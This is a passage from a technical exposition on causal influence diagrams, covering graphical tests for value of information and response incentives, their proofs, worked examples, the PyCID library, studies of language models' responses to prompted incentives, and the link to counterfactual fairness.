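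With only one decision, a single round of removals is enough. By completeness, each requisite observation is material in some model. Removing links that an optimal policy does not need does not change that model's best expected utility, and then removing the requisite observation still lowers it. The observation therefore remains requisite in the reduced diagram.

### Why completeness needs more than an open path

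D-separation alone does not establish completeness. D-connected variables are dependent in at least one model, but dependence between an observation and the utility does not guarantee that the observation is useful, for two reasons.

An observation may change the spread of possible utilities without changing their average. For example, the agent might learn from it whether its payoff will be exactly 0.5 or is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The payoff depends on the observation, but its expected value is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter to an agent that maximises expected utility.

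An observation may also change the average utility without changing the best decision. In Carey's earlier example, U = X + D, a higher X raises the agent's utility, but D = 1 is best whatever X is, so observing X has no value.

A proof of completeness therefore has to construct, for any diagram with an open path, a model in which losing X lowers the best attainable utility. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* describes the simplest such model, in which the agent earns 1 only by matching a hidden bit that X reveals. Without X, the agent's best expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5.

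Completeness means that nobody can improve the test without information beyond the arrows. Any stricter graphical test would rule out some variable in a diagram where that variable has value in at least one model.

### How the test developed

The graphical test came three decades after Howard's 1966 definition of the value of information. In 1998 Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon used d-separation to detect observations that a decision-maker can ignore. Their criterion allowed several decisions but only one utility node. In the same year Shachter showed that his "Bayes-ball" algorithm, the basis of the backward search above, could be used for a similar purpose, though he defined requisite observations less formally.

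These researchers mainly wanted to speed up computation. Nielsen and Jensen's *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (1999) explains that a strategy is in principle a function of everything in a decision's past, and that including irrelevant variables wastes effort. They pointed out that a version of Bayes-ball did not correctly identify the relevant past, and offered an algorithm they described as complete. In 2001 Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson proposed repeatedly removing nonrequisite links, which gives the same final diagram whatever the order of removal. The term "minimal reduction" comes from their paper.

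Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen's condition wrongly treats the observation under test as known, along with all the other observations, and fails to treat the decision as known. Read literally, the condition blocks every path from an observation at its start, so high school would count as unnecessary for predicting grades, even though accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 without it. Removing high school from the known variables would not fully repair the condition, because the decision would still not be treated as known. The path gender → predicted grade → accuracy would then be open, and gender would count as requisite.

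The other problem is in the proof. Nielsen and Jensen argue that an observation is requisite if the probabilities of the utility depend on it. But the example U = X + D shows that these probabilities can depend on an observation that doesn't improve the best attainable utility.

Everitt and colleagues supplied the missing argument for single decisions in a 2019 preprint. They used different terms then, saying that a variable with positive value of information faced an "observation incentive" and calling the reduced diagram the "trimmed graph". They still credited Nielsen and Jensen with a completeness proof, but doubted that its notion of a required variable matched their own. By 2021 they had concluded that the earlier proof was flawed and described theirs as the first correct one. Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim had independently reached the result in a 2020 paper, as had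 Sanghack Lee and Bareinboim in another paper that year.

Earlier work on the graphical test mainly covered variables that the agent already observes, because the goal was faster computation. The preprint also applied the test to unobserved variables. Later work extended the test to diagrams with several decisions, and *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk and colleagues, 2022) proves completeness for one broad class of them.

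## Testing whether every optimal policy must respond to a variable

A variable can have positive value of information even when no policy can respond to it, as altitude does for the pilot whose sensors are broken. Carey and colleagues used this case to argue that value of information overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour, because it includes the benefit of observations the agent cannot make. They proposed a concept that covers the changes a decision-maker can respond to and has a reason to respond to.

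### The definition

A policy responds to a structure variable X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some noise setting ε for which

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

A policy responds to X if setting X to some value x can change the decision while all the noise stays the same. X has a response incentive in a model if every optimal policy responds to X. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if at least one model with that diagram has such an incentive.

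The word "every" matters when several policies are optimal. Suppose university grades had nothing to do with schooling, so that any prediction was right half of the time. All sixteen deterministic policies would then be optimal. A policy that predicts the high school value would still respond to race, but one that always predicts 1 would not, so race would have no response incentive. A system trained on the objective might still respond to race, so an auditor cannot rule out that behaviour by showing that there is no response incentive.

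The definition is also easy to satisfy because it requires only "some intervention" and "some noise setting." The decision has to change in just one set of circumstances, however rare, and the intervention may give X a value that it never takes in ordinary use. The definition doesn't require the response to be sensible, which matters if X is an instruction to shut down.

A policy's own random draw is part of the noise, so it stays the same under the intervention. A policy that ignores its inputs and decides by tossing a coin therefore does not respond to anything, even though its decisions vary.

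Everitt and colleagues note that earlier work on influence diagrams used "responsiveness" for the opposite relation, in which a variable reacts to the decision. A variable downstream of the decision can never have a response incentive, because changing it can't affect a choice the agent has already made.

### The test on the arrows

The graphical test builds on the one for value of information:

1. Find out which of the agent's observations are requisite.
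2. Delete the information links from all the others, which gives the minimal reduction.
3. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in the remaining diagram.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if there is such a path. All the deleted links point into the decision, so only the last arrow of a path can be missing. The variables that meet the condition are therefore the requisite observations and all their ancestors. An analyst can find them all by tracing the arrows backwards from each requisite observation.

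The earlier version of the test, by Carey and colleagues, gives the same results but splits the requirement into three conditions. There must be a directed path from X to some observation W and one from the decision to some utility node U, and W must be d-connected to U given the decision and the other observations. This form helps explain why a variable fails the test. In their lecturer example, student illness fails the first condition because no observation depends on it, the paper reviews fail only the third, and the number of graduate students meets all three. If the decision had no effect on any utility, the second condition would fail and no variable could have a response incentive.

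### Both tests on the university diagram

The university diagram contains an example of every combination of answers.

| Variable | Admits value of information | Admits a response incentive |
|---|---|---|
| High school | yes | yes |
| Race | no | yes |
| Education | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no |

High school is a requisite observation, so its information link stays in the minimal reduction. In the invented model, the only optimal policy predicts the high school value. Setting that value to 1 therefore changes the prediction for every applicant who would otherwise have had a 0.

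Race has no value of information because high school is already an input to the predictor. But the directed path race → high school → predicted grade remains after the reduction, so race admits a response incentive, and the invented model has one. Adding race to the predictor's inputs would change neither result, because the new link would be nonrequisite. Step 2 would delete it and leave the path through high school in place.

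Education gives the opposite result. The diagram admits value of information for it but not a response incentive, because no path of arrows leads from education to the prediction. If a private tutor improved an applicant's education without changing their school, the applicant's true grade might rise, but the prediction would stay the same. The diagram also admits value of information but not a response incentive for the true grade, for the same reasons.

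Gender has an arrow into the decision, so a policy could respond to it. But this link is nonrequisite, and deleting it removes the only path from gender to the decision.

Value of information depends on whether a variable gives the agent information about the utility that it doesn't already have from another source, and that information can flow against the arrows. A response incentive depends on the variable's influence on the decision, which flows only along the arrows but can pass through another observation.

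### Proof that the test is sound

Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision D. To show that no model with this diagram has a response incentive on X, we only need to find, for each model, one optimal policy that does not respond to X.

For any such model, Lemma 25 from the previous section provides an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Under this policy, for any value x and any noise setting ε, do(X = x) can change only X and its descendants in the reduced diagram. We can show this by induction on the variables, ordered so that parents come before their children.

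Let V be such a variable, and suppose the claim holds for everything earlier in the list. None of V's parents can be X or a descendant of X, because V would then be a descendant of X. So V's parents have the same values with and without the intervention. V's noise term and function are also the same, because the intervention replaces only the function for X, so V keeps its value.

The decision is one of these variables. Its only parents under the chosen policy are the requisite observations, and by assumption no directed path leads from X to the decision through any of them. So Dₓ(ε) = D(ε). Since x and ε were arbitrary, the policy never responds to X, so X has no response incentive.

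This argument proves slightly more than the theorem requires, because the policy from Lemma 25 is the same for every X. A single optimal policy therefore avoids responding to all the variables that the test rules out. A designer need not worry that a system can avoid responding to one of them only by responding to another. The earlier proof by Carey and colleagues constructs a separate policy for each X by fixing the values of only the observations downstream of X. This proves soundness but does not show that one policy can work for all these variables.

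### A small model in which a response is necessary

To prove completeness, one must construct, for any diagram that passes the test, a model in which every optimal policy responds to X. A version of the calorie recommender illustrates the construction when the path to the utility contains a collider.

Suppose that a user is either active (1) or inactive (0), with equal probability. A step counter's reading shows which, but a fault that is present half of the time reverses the reading. A warning light comes on when there is a fault, as long as the battery is charged. If the battery is dead, the light stays off. The recommender sees the reading and the light, and chooses a high (1) or low (0) calorie intake. It earns 1 if the intake matches the user's activity and 0 otherwise. In ordinary use the battery is always charged. The diagram has these arrows:

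- battery → light ← fault
- fault → reading ← activity
- light → recommendation ← reading
- recommendation → fitness ← activity

The light is a requisite observation because the path light ← fault → reading ← activity → fitness is open. The path's only collider is the reading, which the recommender observes. So the light keeps its information link, and the battery has a directed path to the recommendation.

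The only optimal policy is to follow the reading when the light is off and reverse it when the light is on. This policy always earns 1. It is unique because the four combinations of reading and light are equally likely and each one reveals the user's activity with certainty. The table shows what happens if somebody removes the charge from the battery.

| Fault | Activity | Reading | Light, battery charged | Recommendation | Light, battery dead | Recommendation |
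|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The recommendation changes in both cases with a fault, so the battery has a response incentive. Observing the battery would have no value in this model, since its state never varies and the recommender already gets the maximum utility. The incentive exists only because an intervention can give the battery a state it doesn't otherwise have.

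### Proof that the test is complete

Everitt and colleagues build a similar model for every diagram that passes the test. Most variables in their construction take the values −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying two signs does the same job as the exclusive-or of two bits, since the product shows whether the signs agree, and 0 stands for a lost signal. The construction has six steps:

1. Choose a directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction that contains only one requisite observation, W. Since W is requisite, there is also an open path from W to some utility U downstream of D.
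2. Number the forks on this open path S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ, starting from the end nearest W. Give each one an independent random sign, −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the first arrow on the path points away from W, then W itself takes the place of S₀.
3. Between each pair of neighbouring forks, Sᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ, there is a collider. Set it to the product of their signs. Because the path is open, the agent observes either the collider or one of its descendants. Let the variables in between copy the product, so that the agent learns whether the two signs agree but not what they are.
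4. Set X to 1. Where the path from X meets the path from S₀, multiply the two values, so that W normally equals S₀.
5. Let the utility be D × Sₘ. The agent then earns 1 by matching the last sign, −1 by choosing the opposite sign and 0 by choosing 0.
6. Let every other variable on the chosen paths copy the one before it, and set all variables off the paths to 0.

In the recommender example, X is the battery, W is the light, S₀ is the fault, the collider is the reading and S₁ is the activity.

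The agent can recover the last sign by multiplying W by all the products it observes. With two colliders, this gives S₀ × (S₀S₁) × (S₁S₂). Every sign except the last appears twice and cancels, which leaves S₂. This policy always gets a utility of 1, which is the maximum, so every optimal policy has expected utility 1.

Now consider do(X = 0), which also sets W to 0. The agent still sees the products, but reversing all the signs at once would leave them unchanged, so they give no information about whether the original Sₘ was −1 or 1. Under this intervention, any policy's decision multiplied by the original Sₘ therefore averages 0. Without the intervention, the same average is 1 for an optimal policy. The intervention must therefore change an optimal policy's decision in at least one noise setting, so every optimal policy responds to X.

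Some of these variables may be the same node, in which case the functions need small changes. For example, if X is the first fork, it takes a random sign instead of the constant 1, and the intervention replaces that sign with 0. If X is on the path from S₀ to W, it copies S₀.

The chosen paths may also cross, in which case a shared node might have to carry two signals. Everitt and colleagues reroute paths where they meet. The 2020 proof by Carey and colleagues instead gives each variable a list of values, one for each path, so that signals sharing a node don't mix. As printed, that proof is flawed because one of the values in W's list is S₀ itself, unaffected by X. An agent that observes W could use that value and ignore X, so the model would not have the response incentive. The later construction by Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem because W holds a single number.

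The same construction completes the previous section's argument about value of information. Let X be any variable that is requisite after the analyst adds the link X → D, and let W be X. With the link, the agent can always get utility 1. Without it, the agent sees only the products, which give no information about Sₘ, and its best expected utility is 0. So X has positive value of information in this model.

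### Observing a variable in order to cancel its influence

Everitt and colleagues introduce response incentives as a generalisation of material observations, reasoning that a material observation influences optimal decisions. Carey likewise calls materiality a special case of response incentives. This is true of diagrams but not of every model. In a diagram, a requisite observation keeps its link to the decision and so passes both tests.

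Suppose the recommender can observe the fault directly and has no warning light. The best policy is to follow the reading if there is no fault and reverse it if there is one. The fault is a material observation, since the recommender's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.5 without it. But if somebody introduces a fault in a working tracker, the reading flips, the recommender sees the fault and reverses the reading, and the recommendation stays the same. Repairing a faulty tracker doesn't change the recommendation either. The only optimal policy never responds to the fault, so the fault has no response incentive.

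The decision rule uses the fault as an input, so changing the fault value given to the recommender without changing the reading would change the recommendation. But the definition of a response incentive compares decisions after the intervention has had all its effects, and here the effect through the reading exactly cancels the direct one. Many systems observe a variable, such as a thermometer's calibration or the accent of a speaker being transcribed, to correct for its effect on another input. Such a variable can be valuable to observe even if changing it wouldn't change the output.

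### Duplicate observations

A response incentive can also disappear because the agent has more than one source for the same information. Take the earlier recommender with two step counters, neither of which is material alone. Suppose each counter shows the user's activity exactly, as 0 or 1, and the recommender again earns 1 for matching it. Any optimal policy must choose 0 when both counters show 0, and 1 when both show 1. The counters never disagree in ordinary use, so an optimal policy can choose either 0 or 1 in each of the two cases where they would disagree, which gives four optimal deterministic policies.

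| Policy | Responds to counter 1 | Responds to counter 2 | Responds to activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow counter 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Follow counter 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Choose 1 only if both show 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Choose 1 if either shows 1 | yes | yes | yes |

Neither counter has a response incentive, because for each counter, some optimal policy ignores it. Activity does have a response incentive, even though the recommender cannot observe it. Changing a user's activity changes both readings, and every optimal policy must then change its recommendation.

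So a variable can be certain to influence the decision even though no single observation is certain to carry that influence. An analyst with a numerical model of this system who checked the inputs one at a time would find no incentive to respond to any of them, and might wrongly conclude that there was no incentive to respond to their cause. The analyst could make the same mistake with two inputs that both reveal a protected attribute.

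Two counters can both lack a response incentive even if they are not perfect copies. Suppose each is independently wrong with probability 0.1. Following either one makes the recommender right with probability 0.9. With both, it is right whenever they are both correct (probability 0.81) and half the time when they disagree (probability 0.18). This again gives 0.9, so the second counter adds nothing and neither has a response incentive. With a third counter of the same kind, following the majority raises the probability to 0.972, so all three are material. Each also has a response incentive, because its reading determines the majority whenever the other two disagree.

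### Response incentives on sets of variables

Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, which captures what the two counters have in common. The extended definition uses soft interventions, which can replace a variable's function with any other function of the same parents and noise term, not only a constant. A software update that made a counter report the opposite of the user's activity would be a soft intervention.

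A policy responds to a set of variables if some choice of soft interventions, one on each variable in the set, changes the decision under some noise setting. The set has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. An update that reversed both exact counters would turn two 0s into two 1s, or vice versa, and every optimal policy would change its recommendation. The pair therefore has a response incentive, although neither counter has one on its own.

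Any new response incentives here come from changing several variables at once. Soft interventions alone would not add any, because in any one noise setting a soft intervention gives each variable in the set a definite value, and an ordinary intervention that set the same values would lead to the same decision. Soft interventions do make it easy to see how sets and their members are related. A variable's function can be replaced with the original function, which amounts to not intervening on that variable. So if any member of a set has a response incentive, the whole set has one too.

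According to Carey, a diagram admits a response incentive on a set of variables if and only if at least one member of the set has a directed path to the decision in the minimal reduction. Both step counters are requisite, so each passes this test individually. The diagram doesn't show that one counter duplicates the other, because that depends on the functions.

Duplicates therefore cannot cause the graphical test to miss an incentive. If every variable in a set fails the test, the optimal policy from Lemma 25 ignores them all, and no combination of changes to them can affect its decision. An analyst working from the diagram can test variables one at a time, but one who calculates response incentives from a numerical model also has to check combinations of variables and their shared causes.

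## From a possible incentive to an actual one

When a diagram has no suitable path, the two graphical tests rule out the incentive in every model with that diagram, but a suitable path shows only that at least one such model has it. That model may be very unlike the system under review. The completeness proof, for example, uses artificial signs and products. Carey therefore presents the criteria as tools for ruling incentives out. An analyst needs at least rough numbers to learn whether a system actually has an incentive that its diagram allows.

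### An informative signal with no value

Suppose a machine works on 90% of days. A sensor reports its state correctly 80% of the time. An agent sees the sensor, guesses whether the machine is working, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The diagram has four arrows:

- state → sensor → guess
- state → score ← guess

The path sensor ← state → score is open, so the sensor passes both tests. The table gives the probability of each combination of reading and state, for this sensor and for a better one.

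| Sensor accuracy | Reading | Machine working | Machine broken | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | working | 0.72 | 0.02 | working |
| 80% | broken | 0.18 | 0.08 | working |
| 95% | working | 0.855 | 0.005 | working |
| 95% | broken | 0.045 | 0.095 | broken |

With the 80% sensor, a "broken" reading raises the probability of a broken machine from 0.1 to about 0.31, which is still less than half, so the best guess remains "working". The agent scores 0.9 with or without the sensor, so the value of information is 0. The only optimal policy always guesses "working", so neither the sensor nor the state has a response incentive.

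With the 95% sensor, the agent should follow the reading. It then scores 0.95, so the sensor is worth 0.05. Changing the sensor or the machine's state now changes the guess, so both have a response incentive.

In general, let p be the probability of the more likely state and q the sensor's accuracy, both at least 0.5. The agent's best score is p without the sensor and the larger of p and q with it, so

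VoI = max(0, q − p)

When p is 0.9, the sensor has no value at any accuracy from 50% to 90%. The value is zero for half of all combinations of p and q between 0.5 and 1. By contrast, the sensor and an uncertain state are statistically independent only if q is exactly 0.5. An analyst can therefore usually assume that d-connected variables are dependent, but cannot assume that a requisite observation has value.

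### Graded predictions

The sensor has no value because the agent has only two options, and the information is too weak to make it switch. A finer choice can give the sensor value. Suppose the agent instead reports a number r between 0 and 1 and loses (r − S)², where S is 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is broken. Its best report is the probability that the machine works. Without the sensor, it reports 0.9 and expects to lose 0.09. With the 80% sensor, it reports about 0.97 or 0.69, depending on the reading, and expects to lose about 0.075, so the sensor is worth about 0.015.

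Under squared error, the value of a signal equals the variance of the agent's best predictions after seeing it. The value is zero only if the signal never changes the best prediction, which for an uncertain two-valued state requires the signal to be independent of the state. A signal can have value even if the agent can't answer on a continuous scale. The sensor has no value if the agent may answer only 0 or 1, but adding 0.5 as a third option raises its value to 0.015.

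A program that scores applicants may have an incentive to respond to a variable even when a program that only accepts or rejects them has none. If training rewards accurate scores and a later step applies a cut-off, the decision node should represent the score.

### Calculating an incentive in a specified model

With a complete SCIM, an analyst can replace the graphical tests with a calculation. Let **o** stand for one combination of values of the agent's observations. The best expected utility is

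V* = Σ P(**o**) × max E[U | **o**, d]

where the sum runs over all combinations **o** and the maximum over all decisions d. The procedure for a variable X that is not downstream of the decision is as follows:

1. Calculate V* with and without the link from X to the decision. The difference is the value of information.
2. Return to the original set of observations. For each combination, list every decision that reaches the maximum, including ties. If a combination never occurs, list all decisions.
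3. For each noise setting and each value x, find the observations with and without do(X = x). Put the two combinations in the same group, and merge groups that overlap.
4. Look for a decision in each group that is optimal for all its members. If every group has one, some optimal policy never responds to X, so there is no response incentive. If any group lacks one, every optimal policy responds to X.

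Grouping avoids listing every optimal policy, of which there can be very many. Randomised policies don't need a separate check, because a mixture is optimal only if every policy in it is optimal.

In the sensor example, an intervention on the sensor can turn either reading into the other, so both belong to one group. At 80% accuracy, guessing "working" is optimal for both readings, but at 95% no single guess is optimal for both.

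At exactly 90%, the two guesses are equally good after a "broken" reading. Following the sensor and always guessing "working" are then both optimal, so there is no response incentive. An analyst who examined only the policy that follows the sensor would wrongly conclude that there was one.

### How large an incentive is

The value of information is measured in units of utility. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies this value by ten without changing which policies are optimal, so the value is meaningful only relative to the range of utilities at stake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

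A response incentive is, by definition, either present or absent. One way to measure its size is by how much expected utility the agent would lose if it had to use a policy that does not respond to X. This loss is positive exactly when X has a response incentive. It equals V* minus the expected utility of choosing, for each group in step 3, the single decision with the highest expected utility.

| Variable | Value of information | Cost of not responding |
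|---|---|---|
| Sensor with 80% accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor with 95% accuracy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| High school, in the university model | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Race, in the university model | 0 | 0.4 |
| Step counter fault that the recommender observes directly | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows show how far the measures can diverge. The university's predictor can avoid responding to race only by giving up everything it gains from high school. The calorie recommender loses nothing, because its best policy already cancels the fault's effect.

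### Software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that automates much of this work. Once the user enters the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, the library can run both graphical tests on a diagram with one decision. If the user also adds probabilities and functions, it can find an optimal policy, calculate expected utilities under interventions, and quantify the value of information.

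The 2021 version cannot measure response incentives in a numerical model. It describes variables by conditional probabilities, which do not determine what values the variables would have taken under an intervention with the same noise. Fox and colleagues listed support for structural causal models, and with it quantitative response incentives, as future work. A user can work around this by adding every noise term to the diagram as a chance node, which makes the other non-decision variables deterministic. The user can then fix the noise nodes and compare the decision with and without the intervention.

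Development of PyCID appears to have slowed. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page offers version 0.8.2, which dates from September 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no commits in the 90 days before August 2025. PyCID depends on the library pgmpy, which reached version 1.1.2 in April 2026, according to piwheels' *pgmpy* page. Later versions of pgmpy once caused bugs in PyCID, so the developers had to restrict it to an old one, as Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* shows. It is safer to install PyCID in a separate environment and first check it on an example with a known answer, such as the sensor.

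Earlier researchers worked mainly on reducing the amount of computation. The direct approach, which Ezawa used in 1994, is to build and solve a separate diagram for each set of observations. In *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, which dates from 1997, Dittmer and Jensen (2013) gave a shortcut for a single decision with k options that finds the value of every candidate observation in at most 2k passes through the network. "Myopic" means that the method values one observation at a time, so it would find no value in either of the two bits that are useful only together.

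For problems with several decisions, Dittmer and Jensen enlarged a single computational structure, called a junction tree, to handle both early and late observation of a variable. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* instead kept the original tree, treated the variable as observed at each of its possible values in turn, and added up the results. It also identified the requisite observations first, which made the tree smaller.

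### Policies that are only nearly optimal

The theorems concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces exactly. Carey notes that his thesis includes no experiments on AI systems. The size of an incentive helps to extend the results to suboptimal policies. If a trained policy scores within some margin of V*, and the best policy that does not respond to X falls short of V* by more than that margin, the trained policy must respond to X. In the university model, the best policy that does not respond to race scores 0.5, so any predictor with accuracy above 0.5 responds to race, even if it is far from optimal.

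A small incentive may have no effect on the trained policy. If the sensor is 91% accurate, following it raises the expected score by only 0.01 over always guessing "working". The two policies differ only when the reading is "broken", and it takes nearly 7,000 test cases for the expected difference in their scores to reach two standard errors. With the 95% sensor, about 220 are enough. Training that uses too little data or stops early may produce the constant guess with either sensor.

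A policy may also make the opposite error and respond to a variable without any incentive to do so. For example, if a learner has seen ten "broken" readings from the 80% sensor, there is about a 5% chance that most of them came from broken machines. The learner might then follow a sensor that it should ignore.

If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, some optimal policy ignores X, but a trained policy may still respond to it. No policy, even a badly trained one, can respond to X if the original diagram also lacks such a path.

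*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) contains a possible case of a response without an incentive. Language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect for its own advantage. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a constant, which does not change the best policy against a given opponent. GPT-4o still became more selfish as the penalties shrank, and Mistral Large tended to defect more as they grew. With the smallest penalties and Vietnamese prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties, perhaps because it misread the units. The evidence is inconclusive because an agent may have reason to change its play if its opponent also reacts to the scale.

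### Testing a trained system

A tester can check directly whether a trained policy responds to an input by changing that input, keeping everything else the same, including the random seed, and comparing the decisions. A tester who can't control the seed has to run each version many times and compare how often each decision occurs, which can miss changes in individual decisions that cancel out overall.

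Testing for a response to X itself also requires changing the other inputs that X affects. In the calorie recommender, altering only the recorded fault would change the recommendation, although a real fault would not. Finding a difference proves that the policy responds, but finding none rules out a response only in the cases tested, so the test should include cases close to the point where the decision would switch.

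Several studies from 2026 apply this method to incentives stated in a prompt. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they value more. It gave seven models pairs of prompts that differed only in the consequence of success, such as the number of lives saved in a particular country. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations, and judges who could not see the consequences compared the two outputs from each pair. The paper's subtitle describes the result as "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

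An offer of pay could also change a model's output by leading it to imitate a paid person. *Artificial Effort* (2026) separates these effects by independently varying the offer of pay and the request to simulate human behaviour, with a neutral prompt as a control.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives stated only in a prompt did not change behaviour in any of the four tasks where researchers tested them. It distinguishes these from "binding" incentives, which change the task's reward structure, for example by subtracting an expected penalty. It cautions that its result does not mean incentives in general fail to shape behaviour.

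*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports a similar contrast from 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks. Persuasive wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated computing resources to the agent raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But extra resources can make an agent more successful without changing its goals, so the improvement alone is not evidence that the agent responded to an incentive.

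In a causal influence diagram, the text of a prompt is an observation. A sentence that promises a reward adds an information link to the decision, but it does not add a utility node or change the training objective. If the promise was unrelated to reward during training, an optimal policy can ignore it. These null results therefore do not show that a model is insensitive to its training objective. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the objective, retrain the model and compare the resulting policies.

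## Checking dependence on a protected attribute

If a protected attribute such as race or gender has a response incentive, every optimal policy would change some decisions if that attribute changed. This is close to an established definition of unfairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would have had the same probability had their protected attribute been different. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded attributes and Ŷ the prediction. They require that, for all values x, a, a′ and y,

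P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscripts stand for interventions on A, and both sides condition on the person's actual record. The calculation has three steps: abduction uses the record to update the probabilities of the noise settings, action replaces the function for A with the constant a′, and prediction recomputes everything downstream of A.

For an applicant in the invented university model with race 0 and high school 1, we can infer by abduction that the noise flipped the school variable. Changing the applicant's race to 1 then changes the prediction from 1 to 0, as in the earlier example, so the probability of a predicted 1 is 1 in the actual case and 0 in the counterfactual. Carey and colleagues note that this calculation uses the protected attribute whether or not the system observes it.

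Everitt and colleagues restate the definition for the policy of a SCIM. Writing **pa** for the values of the agent's observations, they require

P(Dₐ′ = d | **pa**, a) = P(D = d | **pa**, a)

for every decision d, every a′, and every combination of **pa** and a that can occur. The right-hand side has no intervention, but setting an attribute to the value it already has changes nothing. There are two real differences between the definitions. Kusner and colleagues condition on a person's whole record, while Everitt and colleagues condition only on the attribute and what the agent observes. Kusner and colleagues also compare only values that the attribute can attain, while Everitt and colleagues allow any value in its domain, including one that nobody has.

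### The theorem and its proof

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with one decision, the protected attribute A has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to it.

If the protected attribute A has no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to A. Changing A doesn't change that policy's decision in any noise setting, so the probability of each decision stays the same and the policy is counterfactually fair.

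The other direction is harder because a policy can respond to A and still be fair. Suppose again that grades have nothing to do with schooling and every policy is optimal. A predictor tosses a fair coin and predicts the result for applicants from high school 0 and the opposite for applicants from high school 1. Changing an applicant's race changes their school, which flips the prediction if the toss stays the same. But each prediction has probability 0.5 for every applicant, whatever their race, so the policy is both optimal and counterfactually fair.

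Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition, which requires the two predictions to be equal with probability 1. The coin-tossing predictor fails it. They preferred the original, partly because it is unclear whether adding independent randomness to a prediction is unfair. The two definitions are the same for deterministic predictors.

To prove the harder direction, Everitt and colleagues start from any optimal policy π that is counterfactually fair and construct an optimal policy that never responds to A:

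1. For each combination of observations, list the decisions that π makes with positive probability. All of them must be optimal for those observations, or π would not be optimal.
2. Take any noise setting, and suppose that do(A = a) changes the observations from **o** to **o**′. Every decision on the list for **o**′ must also be on the list for **o**. Otherwise the intervention could produce a decision that π never makes after observing **o**, and π would be unfair.
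3. Apply the same argument in reverse. Every decision on the list for **o** is on the list for **o**′, so the lists are identical.
4. Put all decisions in a fixed order, and let the new policy always make the first decision on the list.

The new policy is optimal and makes the same decision before and after the intervention, so A has no response incentive. In the coin example, both lists contain 0 and 1, and the new policy predicts 0 for everyone.

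Step 3 requires an assumption missing from the published proof. The reverse argument starts from people who actually have the value a and the observations **o**′, so such people must occur with positive probability. They do if every value of A has positive probability given any values of A's parents.

The theorem can fail without this assumption. Suppose all applicants belong to one group and attend a weak, a mixed or a strong school. Pupils at the weak school always get grade 0, those at the strong school always get grade 1, and those at the mixed school are equally likely to get either. If the applicants had belonged to another group, those at the mixed school would have attended the weak or the strong school with equal probability, and the others would have stayed where they were. One optimal policy predicts 0 for the weak school, 1 for the strong school, and tosses a coin for the mixed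 school. It is counterfactually fair, because applicants from the mixed school would have had an even chance of either prediction in both groups. But every optimal policy responds to the group, because whichever prediction an applicant from the mixed school receives, they might have received the other one if they had belonged to the other group.

If some applicants belonged to the other group, this policy would be unfair and the theorem would hold. An applicant from that group who attends the weak school would be certain to receive a 0, but if they had belonged to the original group, they might have attended the mixed school and had a chance of a 1.

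The same assumption makes the two definitions equivalent, provided that the person's record includes everything the agent observes. For any decision, a fair policy has a highest probability of making it, reached after certain observations. This maximum must equal the average probability of the decision over the observations the same people would have had with a different value of A, so the probability must be equally high after each of those observations. Repeating this argument for each set of observations linked by changes in A shows that changing A leaves the probability of the decision unchanged for every person, so conditioning on more of the record makes no difference.

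The theorem covers one attribute at a time. Two protected attributes can be like the two unreliable step counters described earlier, where either one alone is as useful as both. In that case, neither attribute has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can rely on the other instead. But no optimal policy is fair with respect to both.

### Possible unfairness and incentivised unfairness

Kusner and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. Unfairness is therefore possible only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. It is incentivised only if such a path remains in the minimal reduction.

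Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical program that estimates a person's risk of a car accident from their marital status and address. In their diagram, age affects accidents, and race affects where people live. Address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen, and marital status affects none of these. The table gives the results for this program and for the grade predictor.

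| System | Attribute | Path to the decision | Path in the minimal reduction | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident program | Age | no | no | impossible |
| Accident program | Marital status | yes | no | possible, not incentivised |
| Accident program | Race | yes | yes | possible, may be incentivised |
| Grade predictor | Gender | yes | no | possible, not incentivised |
| Grade predictor | Race | yes | yes | possible, may be incentivised |

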